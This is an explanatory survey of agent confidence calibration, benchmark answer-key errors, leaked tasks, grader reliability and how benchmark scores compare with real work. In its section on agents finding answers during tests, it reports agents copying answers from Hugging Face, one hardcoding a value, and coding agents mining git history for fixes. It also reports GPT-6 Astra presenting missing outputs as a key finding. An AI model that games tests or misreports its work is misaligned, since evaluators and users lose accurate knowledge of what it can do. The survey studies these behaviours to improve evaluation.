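*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, January 2026) introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which aims to estimate an agent's probability of success more accurately by using the whole trajectory. It needs the token probabilities from every step and a set of runs already labelled as successes or failures. The method reduces each run to 48 numbers, which describe how token confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, its level at the start and end, and other features of the run, such as the number of steps. A logistic regression converts these numbers into a probability of success.

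The researchers tested it on eight benchmarks: SimpleQA, HotpotQA, StrategyQA, MATH-500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, *Humanity's Last Exam* and GAIA. These are three of the results, for the version that keeps only the most useful features:

| | ECE, stated | ECE, new method | AUROC, stated | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
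| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The comparison gives the new method an unfair advantage, because it learned from labelled runs and the stated confidence did not. Temperature scaling, which also uses labels, reduced the ECE of the final step's token probabilities to 0.071 on SimpleQA and 0.139 on GPQA. On those two benchmarks, most of the new method's remaining advantage is in AUROC. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.436, probably because it can't lower high confidence below 50%, and agents get far fewer than half of those questions right.

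A version trained on the other seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, better than the 0.142 of a version trained on GAIA itself. However, the version trained on the other seven ranked runs less well (0.647 against 0.686). Training on a single benchmark transferred less reliably. For example, a version trained on MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons do not include a baseline that uses only the number of steps, so they don't establish whether the method would outperform one. There is some indirect evidence that it would, since no single family of features was enough by itself, including the family that contains the step count. But the method scores finished runs, for which the final length is known. To use it during a run, a developer would have to refit it on partial runs and compare it with the step number again.

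*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of one finished run and a second model to read it, without token probabilities or labelled runs. The second model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". It finds evidence in the trajectory for or against each smaller claim and states its confidence in that claim. The method then multiplies these confidences.

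They tested it on the harder SWE-bench Verified tasks, on office workflows from EnterpriseOps-Gym, and on long tasks from SkillsBench, with agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The table compares it with asking the same second model, Qwen-3.8 27B, directly for a probability of success. The last row is calculated from the success rates:

| | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
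|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, asked directly | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| ECE, graph | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, asked directly | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, graph | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Brier score, graph | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score, always the success rate | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The graphs greatly reduced overconfidence but hardly improved the ranking of runs. AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.54 on runs by Claude Code. The method's Brier score is about the same as that of a constant forecast, although the constant forecast requires knowing the success rate and the graph method does not.

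Multiplying the confidences seems to help here partly because each extra claim lowers the product, which offsets the second model's overconfidence. On a separate set of EnterpriseOps-Gym runs, the product had an ECE of 0.13, against 0.51 for the average of the same confidences. But the lowest confidence ranked runs better than the product did (0.72 against 0.67).

The graph lets a person see where a low estimate came from. In one run, an agent entered a status that the system rejected, then corrected it and completed the task. The second model did not account for the correction and gave only 10% confidence to the claim that the agent had followed the rules, which lowered the overall estimate to 8%. A reviewer could find that step and overrule the estimate.

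King and colleagues' main results don't include a step-number baseline either. Their method also scores finished runs, so a fair baseline could include a run's final length, which would make the baseline harder to beat.

### Training the agent on how its runs end

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) trains the agent itself to state its chance of eventual success at every step. After the run, each forecast earns a reward of one minus its Brier score. This training requires access to the model's weights and an environment in which the agent can attempt each task several times.

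Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld with four versions of this reward, and included the step-number baseline. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from learning that it usually fails, since its mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The AUROC figures are more informative:

| | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 0.74 |
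| After training | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Step number only, on the trained agents' runs | 0.50 | 0.83 to 0.85 |

Early in a run, when there is still time to act, the trained agent's confidence predicts success better than the step number, which is almost uninformative at that stage. Over the whole run, the step number is the better predictor. A control that rewarded the agent only for writing its confidence in the right format reached 0.71 in the first three steps, so most of the early gain came from rewarding accurate forecasts. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49% before training.

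The trained agent mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step, so that neither the task's difficulty nor the step number could help tell them apart. The untrained agent already had an AUROC of 0.63 on this test, and training made no clear difference. Stated confidence can therefore contain some information that the step number does not, even when the step number is the better predictor overall.

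On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training seemed to improve how well the agent's confidence in the first three steps distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task. But the trained agent's AUROC was still only 0.51, and the control trained only on format scored 0.52.

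## Errors in answer keys, leaked questions and unreliable graders

Calibration scores compare an agent's confidence with its grades, so grading errors can make a well-calibrated agent look miscalibrated. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its answers right and always states 95% confidence. If a tenth of its right answers are marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, and it appears overconfident by 9.5 percentage points.

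More generally, let p be the agent's true accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the key rejects, and b the share of its wrong answers that the key accepts. Then

measured accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no incorrect ones, an agent with a true accuracy of 50% loses 5 points, and one with a true accuracy of 10% loses 1. Wrongly rejected answers therefore lower scores by more points as agents improve.

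Errors in the answer key also lower measured discrimination. Suppose an agent states 100% confidence in its 95 right answers and 0% in its five wrong ones, so its true AUROC is 1. If errors in the key cause a tenth of the right answers (9.5 on average) to be marked wrong, those answers have the same confidence as the ones marked right, and the measured AUROC falls to (5 + 9.5/2)/14.5 = 0.67.

An error in the answer key can leave a consistency score unchanged. An agent that gives the same right answer five times will fail all five times if the key is wrong, but it still counts as perfectly consistent.

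### Checking MMLU by hand

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts judged whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key listed that option. More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, the researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have one.

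The faults cluster in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 of those had the wrong answer in the key. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the virology questions but 91% on those without faults. A model with the same scores that stated 90% confidence on every question would look overconfident by 30 points in virology, almost entirely because of the faulty questions.

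Gema and colleagues also found that removing faulty questions changed models' rankings. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, rose from 16th in virology to joint first. This example is limited evidence, because the first ranking included more models than the second. Also, only 43 questions remained, and the ten models' scores on them ranged from 86% to 93%, a difference of three questions.

In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. The researchers suggest that these models had memorised the answer key, since reasoning should not lead to a wrong answer. That may be true in logic, but many law questions depend on US law without saying so, and a model that answers according to US law could match the key without having seen it.

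### Failures left on easy questions

When a model scores 95% on an old benchmark, people often blame the remaining 5% on bad questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by making "platinum" versions of 15 popular datasets, in which every question should have a clear and correct answer. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, correcting wrong answer keys and removing badly written questions.

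| Dataset | Questions checked | Removed | Key corrected | Share of models' errors due to the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

One GSM8K problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later mentions "the twenty stalls". Many of the reading questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every acceptable answer.

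About half of the errors on GSM8K were real mistakes by the models, though. OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, still got two of the 274 remaining problems wrong, and Mistral Small got 19 wrong. In a Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, when it was the coffee.

Some of the failures followed a pattern. When asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738, reasoning that there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current models may not make the same mistakes. The study still shows that bad questions can hide real failures on tasks that look solved.

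The method takes little work because people check only the questions where a model's answer differs from the key. But it can't find a wrong key that every model matches, so those questions stay in the set and the models' wrong answers count as correct. Experts also make mistakes when they correct a key. The two teams had 100 MMLU questions in common and disagreed on one. According to Vendrow and colleagues, an expert on the earlier project had replaced the right answer to that question with a wrong one.

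### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) is especially prone to wrong answer keys because it kept questions that models failed, and nearly every model fails a question whose key is wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key and all of those passed the screening, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 that passed, or 16%.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds agents for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). About 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). HLE's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

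The exam's organisers found lower rates in their own checks, including the 15.4% mentioned earlier and 18% reported in a September 2025 update to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Some of these facts are hard to settle. In the comments on that post, one commenter says nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, while another, citing an encyclopedia, says people introduced them there but they died out.

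Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Experts reviewed each question, several models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts made the decision. When a question looked repairable, two separate teams proposed corrections. In total, 668 questions were accepted unchanged, 1,143 were repaired and 689 were left as uncertain.

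The eight models tested scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If scores on the other questions didn't change, roughly 18% to 33% of the questions must have had such an error, which is consistent with the other audits. The gain may be slightly inflated because models helped find the errors and suggest corrections, which could bias the new key towards answers that models tend to give.

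Errors in the answer key explain little of the overconfidence of early models like GPT-4o, whose confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 80 points or more. They could matter much more for the best model on the late-2026 leaderboard, whose confidence probably exceeds its accuracy by 15 to 39 points. If correcting the key raised that model's accuracy by 7 to 10 points and left its confidence unchanged, the gap would shrink by between a fifth and two-thirds.

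Before releasing the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling, the Center for AI Safety spent a year correcting its questions using internal checks and feedback from outside experts. Scale AI's page for *Humanity's Last Exam* describes HLE-Rolling as a benchmark for researchers to move to once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, where most of the remaining errors are in the answer key. Correcting the answer key should lower measured overconfidence, but the new edition's harder questions should raise it.

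### τ-bench with and without its faulty tasks

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference outcomes and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared their agents' results on all 50 tasks with those on the 26 clean ones. Accuracy rose significantly on the clean tasks, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. Calibration improved the most. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably.

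The arithmetic above predicts this result, but the 24 tasks may also have been harder than the others. Dropping hard tasks would raise accuracy and reduce measured overconfidence even if their answer keys were right. Correcting the 24 tasks and running them again would separate the two explanations.

τ-bench has errors in the other direction too. The LessWrong post's comments quote *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. If the right outcome is to leave the database alone, for example because the airline's rules forbid a refund, an agent that does nothing at all can pass. Zhu and colleagues calculate that flaws of this kind overstated performance by 38%. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, changes to live websites had broken some of the checks, and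 scores on the web-browser tasks were 28% too low.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. One reason was that every leading model showed signs of having seen some of the tasks in training (TinyFish, *What a benchmark score actually contains*). The other was that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026).

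A test can reject correct work by requiring a detail that the task never mentions. Suppose a bug report asks for an error message when a user enters an impossible date. The project's developers wrote "Invalid date", and their test checks for that exact text. An agent that fixes the bug but displays "This date does not exist" fails the test. If another agent saw the original fix in training, it may remember the wording and pass.

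Leaked tasks can make an overconfident agent look calibrated. Suppose an agent solves 60% of new tasks and always states 80% confidence. If half of a benchmark's tasks have leaked and the agent solves all of those, its score is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%, which matches its stated confidence. On new tasks, however, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

OpenAI switched to the harder SWE-bench Pro. TinyFish reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro. That difference doesn't isolate the effect of the leak, because SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also larger. To measure that effect, a tester would need new tasks as difficult as the original ones, like the problems Scale AI wrote to match GSM8K.

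### Agents that find the answers during the test

An agent with web access may be able to look up a benchmark's answers during the test, even if it never saw them in training. Many benchmarks are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, so an agent that searches for the text of a question may find the answer too. At one point, Bing's search previews displayed some of the answers to GAIA's validation questions, so an agent could read them without opening the page.

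Researchers at Scale Labs found that search agents reached datasets containing the answers for about 3% of questions in HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA. When they blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. This drop changes the overall score by about half a point at most, which matters only when two models are nearly tied. But the true effect may be larger, because agents could still find the answers on other sites.

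Records from Princeton's test harness, the software that runs agents on several benchmarks, show agents taking such shortcuts. *HAL lightning talk* (Kirgis, 2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw the Hugging Face dataset in its search results, went to the benchmark's page and took the answer. In another run, DeepSeek V3 had to reproduce a published paper's results, failed to open a file, and wrote a fixed value into its program instead.

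Coding agents can find answers without going online. A project's code usually comes with its full history. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that agents working on SWE-bench Verified searched this history for later versions of the code, which may contain the developers' own fix.

An agent that copies the answer can be both confident and right, so the copying can be detected only from its trajectory, not from its accuracy or calibration. Kirgis's team had about 25,000 trajectories and used an automated tool to analyse 2,184 of them, since reading them all by hand would have taken far too long.

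### Model graders with and without a key

A language model that grades answers without a key has to know the right answer itself. Mouzouni's grader, called once per answer, approved 38% to 94% of wrong answers, as mentioned earlier. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time and the grader accepts all of its right answers:

| Wrong answers approved | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 38% | 81% |
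| 94% | 98% |

In the last case, an agent that always stated 98% confidence would look perfectly calibrated, although it would really be overconfident by 28 points.

Calling the same grader more often doesn't solve this. Mouzouni splits a grader's error into random variation, which averages out over repeated calls, and bias, which does not. If a grader tends to give long answers higher scores, averaging a hundred calls won't remove that tendency.

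Model graders agree with people much better when they have a reference answer and only need to decide whether two short texts mean the same thing. Vendrow and colleagues used a model grader this way for cases like "five" and "5". Even so, Scale AI warns that graders may disagree on how precise a numerical answer to HLE has to be. Graders can also do fairly well at simple classification. A small model matched human labels 88% of the time when deciding whether a reply was an abstention. In WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Zhu and colleagues found that errors by the model grader overstated performance by only 1.4% to 5.2%.

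Programs that compare answers exactly can mark correct answers wrong. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard includes CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 77.8% to 95.5% after people corrected grading errors by hand. If the agent had stated 95% confidence, the original grades would have made it look overconfident by 17 points.

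If people check a sample of the grades, a tester can estimate a and b and correct the measured accuracy m:

p = (m − b)/(1 − a − b)

With a at zero, b at 38% and m at 81.4%, the formula gives the true accuracy of 70%. Estimating b to within about 10 points takes roughly 100 wrong answers. People would have to mark about 330 of this agent's answers to find that many, and the corrected accuracy would still be uncertain by about 5 points. With b at 94%, a one-point error in m becomes a 17-point error in p, so the formula is nearly useless and the tester would do better to replace the grader.

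### The margin of error on a small test

Even with perfect grades, a small test gives an imprecise score. If an agent attempts n tasks once each and gets a share p right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Tasks | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 26 (τ-bench's clean airline tasks) | ±15 points |
| 30 (one year of AIME) | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | ±3.5 points |
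| 2,500 (HLE) | ±1.6 points |

The formula is rough for small tests. For 24 right answers out of 30, a more exact method gives a range of 63% to 90%. An agent that got that score while stating 90% confidence on every problem might therefore not be overconfident. Chance alone also pushes up ECE in small samples, as described earlier.

Dropping faulty tasks widens the margin of error. At 80% accuracy, going from 50 tasks to 26 raises it from 11 points to 15. Dropping the tasks is still worthwhile if they shift the score by more than about 5 points, because doing so then removes more error than the random error it adds. Nearly half of the airline tasks were faulty, so they very likely shifted the score by more than that.

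### What the remedies cost

For calibration, the most efficient check is probably to review the answers that an agent was confident about but the key marked wrong. Suppose the agent from the start of this section, which is right 95% of the time, answers 1,000 questions. The faulty key marks 145 of its answers wrong, and an expert who reviews them will find that 95 were right. The expert should also check a random sample of the answers marked right, because otherwise every correction would raise the agent's score.

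A full audit is more thorough, but it needs specialists in every subject and may still leave many questions unresolved, as HLE-Verified did with 689. Writing new questions avoids testing models on ones they saw in training, but only until the new questions leak too. Keeping the new questions private delays this, but then outsiders can't check the answer key.

Blocking websites and deleting a project's later history are easy, and testers should do both. But blocking too many websites makes a search test less realistic, so someone still has to check the trajectories for copied answers.

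Reducing random error in agent benchmarks is expensive because halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. TinyFish reports that Princeton spent roughly $40,000 on 21,730 runs, a little under $2 each, but that a single pass through GAIA could cost nearly $3,000. At that price, five passes to measure one agent's consistency would cost about $15,000.

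## Comparison with agents doing real work

Running a benchmark more times makes its score more precise, but it can't show how well an agent will do work that people need done. Evidence about such work comes from ordinary work tasks that people grade by hand, measurements of how long a task an agent can finish, and surveys and logs of agents already in use.

### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tests agents on tasks that its staff do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing a graphic, drafting a short research article and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had about the context a new hire would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without human help. Epoch graded the work against a rubric of what it expects from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch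 could hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six recent models Hong tested in November met the employee standard on any task. The table compares the leading models' work scores with their positions on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

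| | Epoch's benchmark index | Average score on Epoch's work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Nothing in the index suggested a 17-point difference in November. Some of that difference may be due to chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the difference between two averages over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so 17 points is only twice the standard error. The October scores also don't measure consistency, because they include only one attempt per task.

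Epoch's choice of tasks makes the agents look worse. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that agents can do, agents will keep failing the ones that remain.

In some of the failures, agents misjudged their own work. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. In November, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is consistent with the overconfidence of agents that reviewed patches on SWE-bench Pro, though Hong's finding concerns preferences rather than stated probabilities.

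### Work that is mostly right

An agent can meet 82% of the criteria and still complete no tasks. If it has an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. With 20 criteria, that falls to 2%.

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests agents on projects built from thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. No model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks.

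The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis. People compare each result with a paid professional's work and count the share that is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best agent's share rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when the best agent was Claude Fable 5, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). GPT-5.5 got 6.3%, although it had completed 79.5% of the airline tasks in the Princeton study. The two benchmarks test different skills, but a business could not have predicted GPT-5.5's score on freelance projects from its score on airline tasks.

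Benchmarks that resemble real work are not random samples of it either. The reviewers of APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks, used language models to make the tasks harder. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that it is unclear how unrepresentative this made the tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The agent itself usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

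p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve reaches 80% at a task length of h × 4^(−1/b), which is the 80% horizon. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, by a factor that depends on b.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR had earlier warned that its old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

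The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

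### Why an agent with a long horizon fails short tasks

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 99% |

If failures are independent, an agent that does 20 half-hour tasks has a 53% chance of completing them all successfully.

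Real agents may do worse than the curve on very short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. The curve above gives a failure rate of 0.4% on three-minute tasks and 3% on half-hour ones. If both lengths are about equally hard, an agent that fails 3% of half-hour tasks should fail nearly the same share of three-minute ones.

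METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%.

Different patterns of failure can also produce a 50% success rate. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If METR ran each of these tasks six times, GPT-5's pass^6 was about 33%. This is closer to Agent B than to Agent A, because with an average success rate of 50%, an agent like Agent A would have a pass^6 of 1.6%, and one like Agent B would have 50%.

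A time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't apply to other work. METR's November tests also included tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published data on how agents perform in their employees' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with METR-style horizons estimated from scores on Epoch's index. For the same models, the estimated 80% horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest model on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

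The conversion seems too generous. METR's longest 50% horizon in November was 27 hours, and an 80% horizon should be well below that. But even the invented agent's 5.4 hours would be 27 times as long as OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which could greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would cut the invented agent's 80% horizon from 5.4 hours to 1.1 hours. If 19% are impossible, the agent must succeed on 99% of the others, and its horizon falls to 10 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore account for most of the gap, but only if their share is just under 20%. Messier tasks are more likely to be the main cause. METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead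 of running automatic tests.

### Surveys and logs of agents in use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 deployments in depth. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to judge the results. The teams considered reliability their biggest challenge. Their agents may well have low error rates, partly because people keep the jobs short and check the results.

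Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined logs from its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users let the agent act without asking for approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

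These figures don't measure how often the agent makes mistakes. Users who approve every step can reject a bad one without interrupting, so experienced users may interrupt more only because they approve fewer steps individually. Some interruptions only add information. The agent's questions suggest that it recognises some difficult tasks, but nobody knows whether it asked when it would otherwise have failed.

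A company that reviews only the work its agent flags as uncertain can underestimate the agent's error rate. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and flags 100 as uncertain, and staff check those 100 and find mistakes in 30. The company knows of 30 errors, or 3% of all requests. If the agent also got 10% of the other 900 wrong, the true rate is 12%. Complaints would reveal only some of the undetected errors, because a customer who receives too large a refund has little reason to report it.

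### Deciding which cases a person should check

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using old medical records with known answers. In one kind of case, an agent must decide whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and states its confidence, and a policy determines whether the verdict is accepted or the case goes to a clinician. The researchers choose the cheapest policy that reaches a target accuracy on one set of cases, then test it on another set.

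Across 750 cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Despite this similar accuracy, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to raise accuracy to 76%, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet's.

Both review rates look high. If clinicians corrected every mistake they saw, reviewing a random 12% or 13% of cases would raise accuracy to 76% on average. Part of the extra review presumably provides a margin of safety, since an agent qualifies only if the second set of cases gives statistical evidence that the target is met. The result may therefore depend on the qualification rule, how well clinicians perform, and how well each agent's confidence identifies its mistakes.

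This is about as close as research has come to testing whether an agent's confidence is useful at work, but no clinician relied on these verdicts to treat a patient. As of December 2026, no published study appears to link an agent's measured calibration to its error rate in deployment. A company could test for this link by recording the agent's confidence on every job and having experts grade a random sample, including jobs where the agent was confident. At an error rate of 5%, about 460 graded jobs would give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. Comparing error rates at each level of confidence would take several times as many.

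### Where field evidence agrees and conflicts with controlled tests

Evidence from both real work and controlled tests indicates that agents are poor judges of their own output. The evidence from real work also supports stricter grading, since Epoch's rubrics, like the maintainers' criteria in FrontierCode, catch faults that an automatic test would miss.

Benchmark results and results from real work conflict most clearly on which agent is better and by how much. For example, two models with similar benchmark results were 17 points apart on real work. Results on robustness also differ. The agents METR tested did worse as tasks became messier, while those in the Princeton study coped well with changes that were much milder.

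METR finds that 80% horizons have grown at a very similar rate to 50% horizons, so agents can now do longer tasks at the same success rate. But the Princeton study found little sign that newer agents repeat their results more reliably. Both findings can be true if agents now succeed consistently on tasks they used to complete only sometimes, and sometimes complete tasks they always used to fail. People also give more capable agents harder work, so a company's overall failure rate could stay the same even as its agent improves at every task.
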